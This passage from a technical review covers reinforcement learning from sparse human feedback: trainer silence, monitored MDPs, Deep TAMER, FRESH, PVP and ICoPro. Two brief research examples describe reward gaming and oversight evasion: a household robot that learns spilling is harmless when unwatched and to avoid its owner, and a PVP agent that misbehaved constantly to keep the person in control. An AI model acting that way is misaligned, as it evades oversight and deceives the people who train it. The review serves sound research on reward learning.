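To find out how people train, the researchers had volunteers teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat arrived every two seconds from one of 12 points, and the dog ran in one of four directions. They classed a session as reward-focused if the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions but fewer than half of the wrong ones. Of 227 sessions, 125 were reward-focused and six were punishment-focused. Another 93 were balanced, with frequent responses to both kinds of action, and three had little feedback of any kind.

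These proportions partly reflect recruitment, since many of the volunteers came from dog-training forums. Among paid workers on Mechanical Turk, about 86% of sessions were balanced and 11% reward-focused. Whether the trainers saw a dog or a robot made no significant difference. A designer therefore can't assume in advance that silence means the same thing for every trainer. However, trainers kept to one strategy in 85% of the sessions in the first volunteer study.

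That study compared SABL with two algorithms that averaged numerical feedback, one ignoring silence and the other counting it as zero. SABL learned all 12 correct responses in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for the others. In this comparison SABL assumed a balanced trainer, so it also ignored silence. Its lead came from treating feedback as evidence about which action is correct, as Advise does.

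The second study tested the use of silence itself. I-SABL learned the full task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, and needed significantly fewer steps. Only 26 people finished training an agent. In an earlier account of the same experiments, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues note that SABL was slower than in the first study. They attribute this to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, whose silences SABL ignored. In simulations, I-SABL did about as well as SABL even with balanced trainers, so having to learn the trainer's strategy did little harm to performance. However, the dog's choices did not affect which rat came next, so the user studies did not test what happens when an inferred judgement is used to estimate the values of earlier states.

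The model also assumes that the trainer has a single correct action in mind and regards all others as equally wrong. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) points out that silence may also mean confusion, or "not bad, but not good either". In its model, the probability of praise falls gradually with the distance between the agent's action and the one the trainer prefers. If praise falls off at a typical rate, a trainer who praises the preferred action 90% of the time and criticises even the worst action only 30% of the time is silent after 10% of preferred actions, 33% of those one place off and 62% of those two places off. The researchers report that their algorithm outperformed I-SABL in tests with human trainers, 40 of whom trained a virtual dog. The algorithm needs actions with a meaningful distance between them, such as positions along a wall or levels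 of brightness.

### Missing rewards as a formal problem

Other researchers set aside the trainer's psychology and ask what an agent can learn when it sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but its performance depends on the reward from all of them. Paul Christiano described this problem in 2016 as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) included it in a list of research problems.

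Semi-supervised reinforcement learning takes its name from semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The agent can still learn from an unlabelled step in the corridor that moving right from S2 leads to S3. It loses this information if it discards the step because the reward is missing. Amodei and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions for the unlabelled episodes, giving less weight to the less certain ones.

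*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) added a description of why a reward is hidden. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task, made up of states, actions, rewards and rules for how actions change the state. A monitored one (Mon-MDP) combines a process for the environment with a process for the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. In the corridor, the environment's state is the agent's cell, and the monitor's state is whether the person is in the room. The agent might also have a bell to call the person, with a penalty of 0.1 per ring. After each step, the agent receives either the true reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "not observed". Its goal is to maximise the true rewards, seen and unseen, minus the penalties for ringing.

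The symbol ⊥ distinguishes a hidden reward from a reward of zero. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody scolds it, but the spill is as bad as if the owner were home. If the robot records a zero, it learns that spilling is harmless when nobody is watching. It may also learn to avoid its owner, because it receives −1 for mistakes the owner sees and records zero for the rest.

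A Mon-MDP also differs from a task with sparse rewards, in which most rewards are zero but the agent sees every one. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates the difference with a small world containing a large coin and a small one. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its total reward. Many algorithms explore by assuming that anything untried is excellent. Such an agent assumes both coins are excellent, takes the small one because it is closer, and never learns that the large one is worth more. To learn the best policy, it must first press the button, even though the best policy does not include pressing it.

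How well an agent can do depends on which rewards it could ever see. Parisi and colleagues proposed keeping a table of reward estimates, based on the rewards the agent has seen, and using them when the reward is hidden. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, list the conditions under which this method provably converges to the best policy. The states and actions must be countable, and the agent must be able to visit every combination of environment and monitor state without limit. Each action's reward must have some chance of being visible, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning that it either shows the true reward or hides it. In the corridor, the person may therefore be away most of the time, as long as they are sometimes present for each of the eight moves.

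If the agent can never see some rewards, no method can guarantee the best policy, because tasks that differ only in those rewards look identical to it. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) aim for the best policy in the worst of these tasks, where those rewards all take their lowest possible values.

For example, let rewards in the corridor range from −1 to 1, and suppose the person can never see a move made in S1 or S2. The agent knows that finishing from S4 gives a reward of 1 and that the other visible moves give 0. Starting in S2, it assumes −1 for the move to S3, so it values the route to the exit at −1 + 0 + 0.81 = −0.19. It values staying at the left-hand end forever at −10, so it moves right. Assuming the lowest reward gives a guarantee that holds in every case, but if the person would have given +1 for every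 move at the left-hand end, the agent forgoes a return of 10 and never finds out.

Pessimism also discourages exploration, because it makes a reward that is hard to observe look as bad as one that is impossible to observe. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore run a second learning process dedicated to observing rewards. The agent assumes the worst about an action only after trying it often enough to be fairly sure that its reward will stay hidden. They prove that the number of steps on which the agent falls clearly short of the worst-case optimum grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Earlier work had shown only that the agent would eventually reach that optimum. On more than four dozen small benchmarks, their algorithm also learned faster than the method from *Beyond Optimism*.

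Human trainers fit this theory poorly. A trainer who only praises never reveals the rewards of bad actions, so much of the task is permanently hidden. Assuming the worst about those actions happens to be correct, because this trainer's silence means disapproval. A trainer who only criticises never reveals the rewards of good actions, and the same assumption makes those actions look as bad as the criticised ones. The formal guarantee holds in both cases but is of little use in the second.

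The table also cannot fill a gap unless the agent has already seen the reward for the same action in the same state. With 40 judgements in 5,000 steps of a video game, that almost never happens. The agent therefore needs a model that carries judgements over to similar states.

### Deep TAMER: predicting the judgement from an image

TAMER learned a model of human feedback, Ĥ(s, a), as a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, which doesn't work on raw screen images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling. As in TAMER, the agent ignores the game's score.

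The network learns from pairs that each consist of one step and one judgement h. The loss for a pair, which training makes as small as possible, is

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

The weight w is the probability that the person meant this judgement for this step. Warnell and colleagues assume that people respond between 0.2 and 4 seconds after the behaviour they are judging, and that every delay in this range is equally likely. A step's weight is the time it overlaps with the window from 4 to 0.2 seconds before the judgement, divided by the window's length of 3.8 seconds. Steps entirely outside the window get a weight of zero, and the agent doesn't train on them.

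Suppose the corridor agent spends one second in each cell and reaches S5 after four seconds. At 4.2 seconds the person presses "good", meaning to praise the move out of S3. The steps in S2, S3 and S4 lie wholly inside the 3.8-second window, so each gets a weight of 1 / 3.8 = 0.26. The step in S1 lies partly outside it and gets 0.21. The intended move therefore counts no more than its neighbours, and if the agent had hesitated in S2, the hesitation would have received the same credit. Only further judgements can distinguish the intended move from the hesitation. In Bowling the agent takes about 20 steps a second, so one press applies to about 76 steps.

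Both the original TAMER and Deep TAMER spread a judgement over recent steps. The original fits only the weighted sum of the steps' predictions to the judgement, while Deep TAMER moves each step's prediction separately towards the full judgement. Warnell and colleagues think Deep TAMER's approach is closer to what people mean.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent observes the screen, takes the action with the highest Ĥ and records when it did so.
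2. When a judgement arrives, it pairs the judgement with every step in the window, stores the pairs in a feedback replay buffer and updates the network on them at once, so that the person sees an effect.
3. Every ten steps it also updates the network on a random sample from the buffer.

People gave a judgement about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network received about four updates from new feedback and ten from old feedback stored in a buffer. The buffer holds only steps that someone judged, so human feedback isn't diluted as it is in DQN's buffer. Silence is treated as missing data. If no judgement follows a step within four seconds, the step never enters the buffer, and the network alone determines its predicted feedback.

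About 1,000 judgements are far too few to train a network to interpret images. So before collecting any feedback, Warnell and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on screens from random play. It compressed two successive screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. They then froze the compressing part and used the feedback to train only a small network of roughly 2,000 weights.

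Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after ten minutes of practice. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Deep reinforcement learning from the game's score had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training, and the original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in 15 minutes.

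Bowling suits this method unusually well. A throw depends on only a few decisions, anyone can see whether the throw was good, and the game's own score arrives late, which puts algorithms that rely on it at a disadvantage. The assumed delay between action and feedback also mattered. A distribution that favoured shorter delays, taken from earlier work on TAMER, gave worse results with eight further trainers. Most trainers had waited to see how many pins fell before giving feedback, two to four seconds after the decisive action. The right delay window might be quite different in another game.

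### FRESH: a model that can decline to answer

A neural network makes a prediction for every input, however unfamiliar, and Deep TAMER acts on all of these predictions. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) wanted an agent that uses a prediction only when the model is confident in it.

In FRESH, the person reviews recordings of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary, and marks actions and states as good or bad. A mark on an action rates that choice alone, regardless of how promising the state is, while a mark on a state rates how much reward the agent can still expect from there. Using recordings removes the problem of delay, because each mark is attached to a particular frame. It also removes some of the ambiguity of silence, because the person can answer "cannot tell" or skip the rest of a recording, and the model doesn't train on either.

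The model assumes that each state has one best action and estimates the probability that each action is the best. When the human marks an action "good", training raises that action's probability, and when the human marks it "bad", training raises the combined probability of all the other actions.

To measure confidence, Xiao and colleagues used an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same purpose. Theirs has shared layers that process the image and then splits into ten "heads" for actions and ten for states. Each head starts from different random weights and trains on a different random selection of the feedback. Where there was plenty of feedback the heads should agree, and where there was little they may not. The model averages their predictions, and its confidence is 1 minus the standard deviation across the heads. The agent then learns by DQN from a combined reward:

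game reward + 0.2 × (1 if the action is the predicted best) + 0.1 × (1 if the next state is predicted good)

Each bonus is zero unless the confidence exceeds a threshold. Because the agent still receives the game's own reward, the person's mistakes need not limit what the agent can eventually achieve.

In Bowling, with 500 marks before training began and more every 30 episodes, FRESH averaged 187 points, 21.4% more than a human expert and about the same as Deep TAMER. The best comparison algorithm without human feedback, a version of DQN, averaged 70.5. In Skiing, with 5,000 initial marks, FRESH matched the expert. It also did better than an agent that only followed the feedback model's recommendations, so the game's reward contributed something that the marks had not. The marks included roughly one "good" for every five "bad", the reverse of the usual bias towards praise, probably because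 the first recordings showed random play.

Xiao and colleagues then tested variations of the system in Bowling, reusing the feedback already collected. Feedback on actions alone worked nearly as well as feedback on both actions and states, but feedback on states alone was not enough. With one head instead of ten, the average score fell below the human expert's and varied much more between runs.

It is less clear that the confidence threshold caused this gain. The best setting accepted about 97% of the action predictions and 85% of the state predictions. The formula for actions also treats action numbers as quantities, so heads split between actions 1 and 4 count as disagreeing more than heads split between 1 and 2. When ten heads divide evenly between two neighbouring numbers, the standard deviation is 0.53, which the best setting accepts. The corridor has only two actions, so this setting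 would never reject an action prediction there. Averaging the ten heads may have helped more than rejecting their uncertain predictions.

Early in training, when feedback was scarce, the bonuses could also trap the agent in a loop like the one in the corridor. The researchers cancelled the bonus with a penalty whenever the screen hardly changed from one step to the next.

### Deep Policy Shaping: predicting a label

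Advise counts the labels in each state, but in a large task nearly every state has no labels. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2021) replaces the counts with a network that estimates the probability that each action is optimal. As in Advise, the agent multiplies these probabilities by its own policy. Human feedback therefore affects which actions the agent tries but doesn't change the task's reward.

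The training loss accounts for C, the probability that a label is correct. Suppose the feedback network gives an action a 90% chance of being optimal and the person labels it "wrong". If labels were always correct, the loss would be 2.30. With C = 0.75 it is 1.20, because the label may well be mistaken. The network's influence also fades over time, which limits the damage if it has learned errors.

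Wei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. A trained program gave the feedback in place of a person. With perfect feedback, averaged over 100 random settings of the algorithm, the method collected 16% more reward over the course of training than DQN alone. With 75% or 60% of labels correct, it did not differ significantly from DQN. A method that added predicted feedback to the Q-values did 6% worse than DQN when 60% of labels were correct. The longer paper, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, explains that the settings were random because it is impractical to repeat training with human teachers until the best settings are found. The algorithm was given the true value of C in every test, which would not be available with a real teacher.

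### A state unlike any the person has judged

All three models fill gaps in the feedback by using similar states, so the hardest case is a state unlike any that received feedback. Suppose the person has praised every move right in S1, S2 and S3 but has never seen the agent in S4, and there is an open trapdoor in front of S5. If the model's only input is the cell number, it will predict praise for moving right from S4 too. Ten models with the same input will all predict praise, so treating their agreement as a sign of confidence would be a mistake.

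A camera image at least shows the trapdoor. The ensemble's heads weren't trained on trapdoors, so their outputs depend on their random starting weights and may differ. In this case the ensemble can help, because disagreement is a sign that the feedback doesn't settle the question. A single network is a poorer guide, since it can assign 99% probability to an action in a state unlike any it trained on.

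However, the heads can disagree only about information that reaches them. In FRESH they all receive the output of the same image layers, and in Deep TAMER an autoencoder trained on random play reduces every input to 100 numbers. If that stage discards the trapdoor, every head processes S4 as an ordinary cell. The heads can also disagree for reasons other than missing feedback, such as a person judging the same move differently on different days. More feedback on S4 would supply the missing information about the trapdoor, but it would not remove that inconsistency.

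The agent can't tell from a low confidence score what the person would have said, so it needs a default. Deep Policy Shaping uses equal feedback probabilities for all actions, which leaves the agent's own policy unchanged and so treats the judgement as missing. FRESH sets the bonus to zero. Because only familiar states can earn a bonus, the agent has a mild incentive to stay where the person has already given feedback. An agent with no task reward, like Deep TAMER's, would have no other signal to guide its actions.

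Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied this problem with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a grid. It earns +1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one, but can't always see these rewards. A DQN agent that used a neural network to predict the hidden rewards came close to the best policy, even in some tasks that are formally unsolvable because certain rewards are never visible. The theory treats all states as unrelated, but the network could generalize from dry plants in watched rooms to dry plants in unwatched ones. Recording hidden rewards as zero, or skipping those steps, could lead to worse policies even with a neural network.

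Mohammedalamen and Bowling also found that generalising can mislead the agent, a problem they call overgeneralisation. For example, a robot praised for watering dry ferns may wrongly expect praise for watering a dry cactus. Whether generalising succeeds depends on how the agent represents the state, how the network generalises and how regular the rewards are. As a remedy, they adapted a cautious method that draws several reward models from an ensemble at each update and improves the policy against the average of the few under which it does worst.

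In S4, suppose eight of ten models predict +1 for moving right and two predict −1. The average is 0.6, so an ordinary agent walks into the trapdoor. An agent that plans for the two lowest predictions expects −1 and turns back. It would also turn back if the dark square were a doormat, and would then never reach S5 unless the person stepped in. If all ten models predict +1, the cautious agent also goes ahead.

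## Carrying human judgements to other states by bootstrapping

A human-feedback model extends a judgement to states that resemble the judged one, while bootstrapping extends it to states that lead to it, even if they look different. For bootstrapping, the agent needs only its own record of which states its actions led to, so it doesn't have to predict the person's judgements.

### From a judged move to the moves before it

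Suppose the person has judged only one move, moving right from S4, and the agent fixes the value of that move at 1. Bootstrapping then gives every other move the value it would have if reaching S5 earned a reward of 1. Moving right ends up with a higher value than moving left in every cell, so the agent learns the whole route from one judgement.

An early judgement works much less well. Suppose the person has judged only S2, and the agent holds right there at +1 and left at −1. The table compares the two cases:

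| Value of moving | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, only S4 judged | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Left, only S4 judged | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| Right, only S2 judged | 0.9 | 1 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Left, only S2 judged | 0.81 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

In the second case, moving left from S3 leads back to the praised cell and is worth 0.9. Moving right leads to S4, where nobody has judged anything. Leaving S4 for S5 ends the episode without a reward and is worth 0, so the agent's best move in S4 is to turn back. That makes moving right from S3 worth only 0.73. The agent therefore moves left from S3 and circles between S2 and S3.

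When praise counted as a reward, the agent also circled, but that was because the praise added up, and a low enough discount factor made finishing the better choice. Here the label fixes a value, so the agent circles because its value estimate for every other known outcome is lower. Lowering the discount factor doesn't help, since going back from S3 is worth γ and going on is worth γ³, which is smaller for any γ between 0 and 1.

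More labels help. If the person corrects the agent in S3, with right at +1 and left at −1, the loop moves one cell along, to S3 and S4. A correction in S4 ends it. The person has then labelled three cells to teach what one label in S4 would have taught, because bootstrapping carries a judgement only to earlier states.

These figures assume that the critic is a table. A neural network might also generalise from S2 to the cells after it. Suppose the labels in S2 give S3 and S4 values of about 0.8 for right and −0.8 for left. The agent then walks straight to S5. TD updates pull the value of right down to 0, first in S4 and then in S3, but the agent still goes right if the value of left stays at −0.8. Once the agent happens to step back from S3 to S2, the replay buffer contains a move with a TD target of 0.9, and the loop returns. Generalisation therefore prevents the loop as long as the later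 cells look like S2 and the agent doesn't try the wrong move. If the later cells look different, their values start near zero and the table's figures apply.

### Proxy value propagation

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) turned this spreading of labels into a training method, PVP, in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. The person watches the agent and holds down a button to take over. With no task reward, the critic learns "proxy values" that represent what the person wants.

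The agent keeps two replay buffers. The novice buffer holds the steps the agent took on its own, each with the state, the action and the next state. The human buffer holds the steps the person controlled, each of which also includes the action the agent would have taken.

From the human buffer, the critic learns to give the human's action a_h a value of +1 and the agent's rejected action a_n a value of −1:

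L_PV = (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

From both buffers, it learns to agree with its own estimate for the next state:

L_TD = (Q(s, a) − γ max Q̄(s′, a′))²

Here a is the action taken and Q̄ is the target network. L_TD is the usual TD loss without the reward. Training minimises L_PV + L_TD, so the value of a human action settles between +1 and its TD target, implicitly averaging the two. The policy then picks the action with the highest value.

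The steps the agent takes without intervention get no label, even though Peng and colleagues take the absence of an intervention as a sign that the person was content. The values of these steps come from the TD loss alone, so a step leading into a takeover gets a high value. The human's action makes the best value in the takeover state close to 1, and with PVP's discount factor of 0.99, the step before it has a target of about 0.99. The agent therefore learns to act differently in a dangerous state but does not learn to stay out of it.

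Each training batch takes half its steps from the human's buffer and half from the agent's. Without this balance, the agent's steps far outnumber the human's. Peng and colleagues describe a driving agent that kept losing the ability to pull away at the start of an episode, although the person had demonstrated it several times, because pulling away takes up only a few steps.

Human feedback can't be fully expressed as a reward of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the agent's rejected one, although this seems simpler. A TD target needs the next state, and nobody knows where the rejected action would have led. Trying it to find out could be dangerous. Only the +1 is usable, and the agent receives it for every step under human control. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful, however much the person helped. It learned to misbehave all the time because it collected the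 most reward when the person stayed in control.

**The link to conservative Q-learning.** Multiplying out the squares in the label loss gives

L_PV = 2(Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)) + Q(s, a_n)² + Q(s, a_h)² + 2

The first term is the central term in conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from a fixed set of recorded data without overestimating the values of actions. By itself, it favours an ever wider gap between the values of the two actions. The squared terms stop the gap from growing once the values reach +1 and −1. This limit matters more without a reward, because nothing else sets the scale of the values. In a test that used CQL's loss instead of the labels, the values grew much larger and the two kinds of action became hard to tell apart.

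Peng and colleagues tested PVP with real people in four simulated environments. One of these, MetaDrive, generates roads with traffic and obstacles, and the researchers tested agents on roads not used in training. A person using a keyboard controlled 14,600 of the 40,000 training steps, and the agent then reached its destination in 86% of test drives. TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm that PVP extends, succeeded in 70% after a million steps with the simulator's reward. An agent trained to copy 30,000 steps of human driving succeeded in 7%, and the best earlier method based on interventions, intervention weighted regression (IWR), succeeded in 47%. With a gamepad, PVP needed 7,400 human steps and succeeded in 92%.

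In CARLA, another driving simulator, the agent saw a bird's-eye image. With PVP, it reached its destination in 73% of tests after 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them human. IWR succeeded in 60%, and TD3 never reached the destination, even after a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive in 16 minutes with 1,200 human steps, while TD3 took 300,000 steps to drive about as well. In MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent must open a door to reach its goal, PVP solved a two-room task that DQN did not.

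Removing the TD loss cut success in MetaDrive from 86% to 22%. That is the most direct evidence that spreading the labels matters, and that the labels alone don't do the work. The researchers made other changes in CARLA:

| Version of PVP | Success in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73% |
| Simulator's reward added | 47% |
| Batches not balanced | 33% |
| No novice buffer | 33% |
| CQL loss instead of +1 and −1 | 27% |
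| Randomness in the agent's actions | 20% |

Randomness hurt performance partly because it made the car swerve unpredictably, and the participants found it hard to react in time. These comparisons are rough because each altered version seems to have been run only once, the amount of human control varied from 2,800 to 12,300 steps, and all scores come from the best version saved during training.

Five students with driving licences also rated the methods out of 5. PVP scored 4.8 for doing what the students intended, 4.8 for performance and 4.7 for how relaxed they felt. IWR came closest, with 4.0, 3.7 and 4.5 respectively.

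PVP assumes an attentive person who always demonstrates the right action. Its feedback is also not very sparse, since people were in control for 19% to 37% of the MetaDrive steps. This may be why circling was not a problem, because a driver who sees the car dawdle or turn back will take over again and label the later steps too.

### ICoPro: rankings in place of fixed values

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ICoPro, a method for much sparser feedback, with labels on at most 1% of the steps. A person looks at short recordings and may name a better action for one step in each. The agent also receives a proxy reward, an imperfect version of the reward its designer has in mind.

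Training repeats three phases:

1. **Data collection.** The agent plays, for 5,000 steps at a time in most Atari games. The program picks segments of 25 steps at random. The person corrects one action in a segment or passes it as good.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The critic trains on all the corrections so far, and on nothing else, until its preferred action matches more than 98% of them.
3. **Propagation.** The critic trains on the proxy reward with TD learning, which spreads the effect of the corrections to other states. It keeps training on the corrections as well.

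A correction does not set a value. It requires only that the corrected action a_L beat every other action by a margin. The margin loss is

max [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_L)

The maximum is over all actions, and m(a) is 0 for the corrected action and 0.05 for the rest. Suppose that in S2 the critic assigns a value of 0.40 to right and 0.43 to left, and the person has said "right". The loss is (0.43 + 0.05) − 0.40 = 0.08. If training raises right to 0.44 and lowers left to 0.39, the loss is zero and the correction has no further effect.

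The margin loss avoids a conflict between labels and rewards. Suppose reaching S5 gives a reward of 1 and PVP's label holds the value of going right in S2 at 1. Going back from S3 to S2 then has a value of 0.9, the same as going on towards S5, and if the reward at S5 were any smaller, the agent would circle between S2 and S3. Under the margin loss, going right in S2 can keep its correct value of 0.81. This already exceeds the value of going left, 0.656, by more than the required 0.05, so the label changes nothing. The drawback is that a ranking adds little value to pass back to earlier states. In the example above, the best value in S2 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44, so S1's target rose by 0.009. ICoPro mostly spreads to other states the proxy reward that follows from the corrected behaviour.

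The propagation phase adds up two TD losses and two margin losses. One TD loss uses the ordinary one-step target. The other uses an n-step target, which adds up the proxy rewards r̃ over n recorded steps before it turns to the target network:

r̃₀ + γr̃₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̃ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q̄(sₙ, a′)

With n = 3, the value of S4 reaches S1 in one update instead of three. Jiang and colleagues used n = 20 in most games. They acknowledge that the n-step loss lacks a theoretical basis here, because the recorded steps may not be the ones the best policy would take. Suppose moving right in S4 is worth 1, and the agent once went right from S1, back to S1 and right again. The three-step target for that first move is 0.729 × 0.81 = 0.59, although the move is worth 0.729. The researchers accept this error so that values spread faster.

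One margin loss uses the person's corrections. The other, which has equal weight, uses the target network's preferred action as a pseudo-label in each state without a correction. States with a correction don't get a pseudo-label because the person's answer is better.

A pseudo-label adds no new information from the person. Jiang and colleagues say it reduces the number of corrections needed and steadies training by keeping the critic close to its earlier policy. It can also preserve a mistake. If the target network assigns the highest value in S3 to turning back, the pseudo-label is "left", and the margin loss pushes the critic towards that choice until a new copy of the critic assigns a higher value to another action.

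The researchers tested ICoPro on ten Atari games, with previously trained agents as simulated labellers. The table gives average scores for the seven harder games, with and without pseudo-labels. In most games, "few" means 2,000 corrections and "many" means 8,000, over two million steps. Boxing had fewer corrections and steps, and Hero had more corrections.

| Game | Labeller | Few, with | Few, without | Many, with | Many, without |
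|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 1,167 | 1,066 | 1,275 | 1,214 |
| Boxing | 66 | 61 | 41 | 62 | 48 |
| Battlezone | 24,485 | 19,969 | 16,465 | 20,030 | 18,112 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 3,368 | 2,785 | 4,818 | 3,874 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,737 | 1,269 | 2,360 | 1,835 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 17,863 | 15,420 | 23,344 | 17,805 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 2,559 | 1,677 | 3,188 | 2,580 |

Pseudo-labels raised the average score in all 14 comparisons, by 10% to 53% with few corrections and by 5% to 31% with many. Individual results are less certain, because the version without pseudo-labels had only three runs and scores varied widely between runs. Removing the fine-tuning phase instead of the pseudo-labels cut the Hero score to 8,398 when there were many corrections, but improved the Battlezone score when there were few.

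Under these conditions, an adapted PVP scored below an agent with the proxy reward and no corrections in six of the seven games, even when PVP had many corrections. Jiang and colleagues blame its fixed values of +1 and −1, which don't adapt to the scale of the rewards. The test was also very different from the setting PVP was built for, since corrections were rare and nobody carried them out in the game. Jiang and colleagues also adapted RLIF, which gives a reward of −1 where a person intervenes and 0 elsewhere, but it learned nothing from so few corrections.

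The Atari tests favoured ICoPro in one respect. The labellers and the new agents had learned from the same proxy reward, the game's points reduced to plus or minus one, so the labels and the reward were unlikely to conflict often. In a simulated highway task, the researchers varied the proxy reward in five ways and gave 1,500 corrections in 150,000 steps. ICoPro avoided crashes and covered distance better than PVP or imitation alone, but the pseudo-labels made little difference, perhaps because there were only five actions to choose from.

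The highway agent learned to overtake at high speed from fewer than 500 corrections by real people and a proxy reward that only penalised crashes. It crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that only imitated the same corrections. The simulated labeller crashed in 10% but drove more slowly. In Seaquest, where the proxy reward doesn't properly reward rescuing divers, the agent trained by people rescued 3.2 divers per episode and the simulated labeller rescued 1.9.

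### How fast a label travels

The target network's delay limits the speed of all this spreading, by an amount that depends on how the agent refreshes the copy.

With periodic copying, a label moves back one step per copy. In the corridor, a label in S4 needs three copies to reach S1. Jiang and colleagues' comparison agents copied the critic to the target network every 2,000 updates. At that rate, a label would take 200,000 updates to reach a decision 100 steps earlier with one-step targets, or 10,000 with 20-step targets. ICoPro also copies the critic immediately after fine-tuning, so the target network includes the latest corrections when propagation begins. It then makes at most one more copy per round, because every copy also changes the pseudo-labels. The researchers used only one copy per round in the three games where two kept the agent from matching its labeller.

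With soft updates, a label's influence begins to spread immediately but builds gradually. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the critic fits its targets perfectly after every update. When the label in S4 changes from 0 to 1, the TD target for moving right reaches half its final value after 7 updates in S3, 17 in S2 and 27 in S1. Each further cell adds about 1/τ updates.

PVP used τ = 0.005, so a label's effect takes about 200 updates to move back one step. MetaDrive runs at ten steps a second, with one update per step, so a label would need about 20,000 updates, half the training, to affect the value of a decision made ten seconds earlier. A real network probably needs fewer updates, because consecutive moments in a drive look alike and a label on one directly raises the values of its neighbours. Even so, bootstrapping alone in PVP seems to link a takeover mainly to the few seconds before it.

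Spreading credit faster doesn't always improve results, and credit that spreads too far can reach steps that don't deserve it. *ROVE* (2026), a method for teaching humanoid robots from interventions, trains its critic over a fixed horizon of steps. Lengthening this horizon from 16 steps to 50 reduced success at wiping a whiteboard from 80% to 65%. *ROVE* tested this on only one task, and the horizon also affected how advantages were calculated, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of spreading credit faster.

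### Real robots and predicted states

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted PVP for physical robots. They kept its two buffers and critic losses but raised τ to 0.05, so the target network copies the critic ten times as fast. Their robots act five times a second and train for about 2,000 steps, with one update per step. By the same calculation as before, a label can travel back about 100 steps, or 20 seconds, by the end of training. With PVP's original τ, the limit would be about ten steps. The researchers did not test how much this change contributed.

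PVP4Real also trains the policy with an imitation loss, −log π(a_h | s), which makes the human's actions more likely. PVP's policy learned from human actions only through the critic, so it depended on the critic's values becoming accurate first. PVP4Real's policy also imitates those actions directly while the critic is still learning.

Training took under 15 minutes per task, including about 7 minutes of human supervision, with no reward or earlier training. A wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor from colour and depth images. It passed a walking person without a collision in 90% of 20 trials, and it succeeded in every test of driving straight and of stopping in an emergency. A policy that imitated a similar amount of human driving had success rates of 45%, 25% and 60% on these three tests, respectively. A four-legged robot learned to follow a person and succeeded in all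 its trials, even when the person turned sharply at the start, which had never happened in training, while the imitation policy lost the person every time.

These results show that PVP's approach works outside simulation, but not how much of the success came from bootstrapping. The real-robot tests included neither plain PVP nor a version without the TD loss. In addition, the imitation policy learned only from demonstrations, without corrections of its own mistakes.

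Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, spread an intervention without a critic. Their method, PPL, predicts where the agent would go if it kept repeating its intended action and shows this path to the person, who takes over if it looks bad. PPL then assumes that the person would make the same correction in the first L predicted states too. For each of these states s̃ it stores the human's action a_h as better than the agent's action a_n, and trains the policy π to minimise

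−log σ( β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃) )

σ is the function 1 / (1 + e^−x), and β, which was set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. The last term of the training objective is an imitation loss on the human's actual steps. If the agent is about to turn back in S4 and the person corrects it, the predicted path runs through S3, S2 and S1. The agent learns "right, not left" for all three cells immediately, because there is no target network to wait for.

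A larger L covers more of the states where the agent is likely to go wrong, but the person's correction is less likely to be right in states further away. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent's return can fall short of the human's. One term in the bound measures the mismatch between the states the agent visits and those with stored preferences, and it shrinks as L grows. Another measures how often the copied correction differs from what the person would do in the same state, and it grows with L. In MetaDrive, L = 4 worked best, which is less than half a second of driving.

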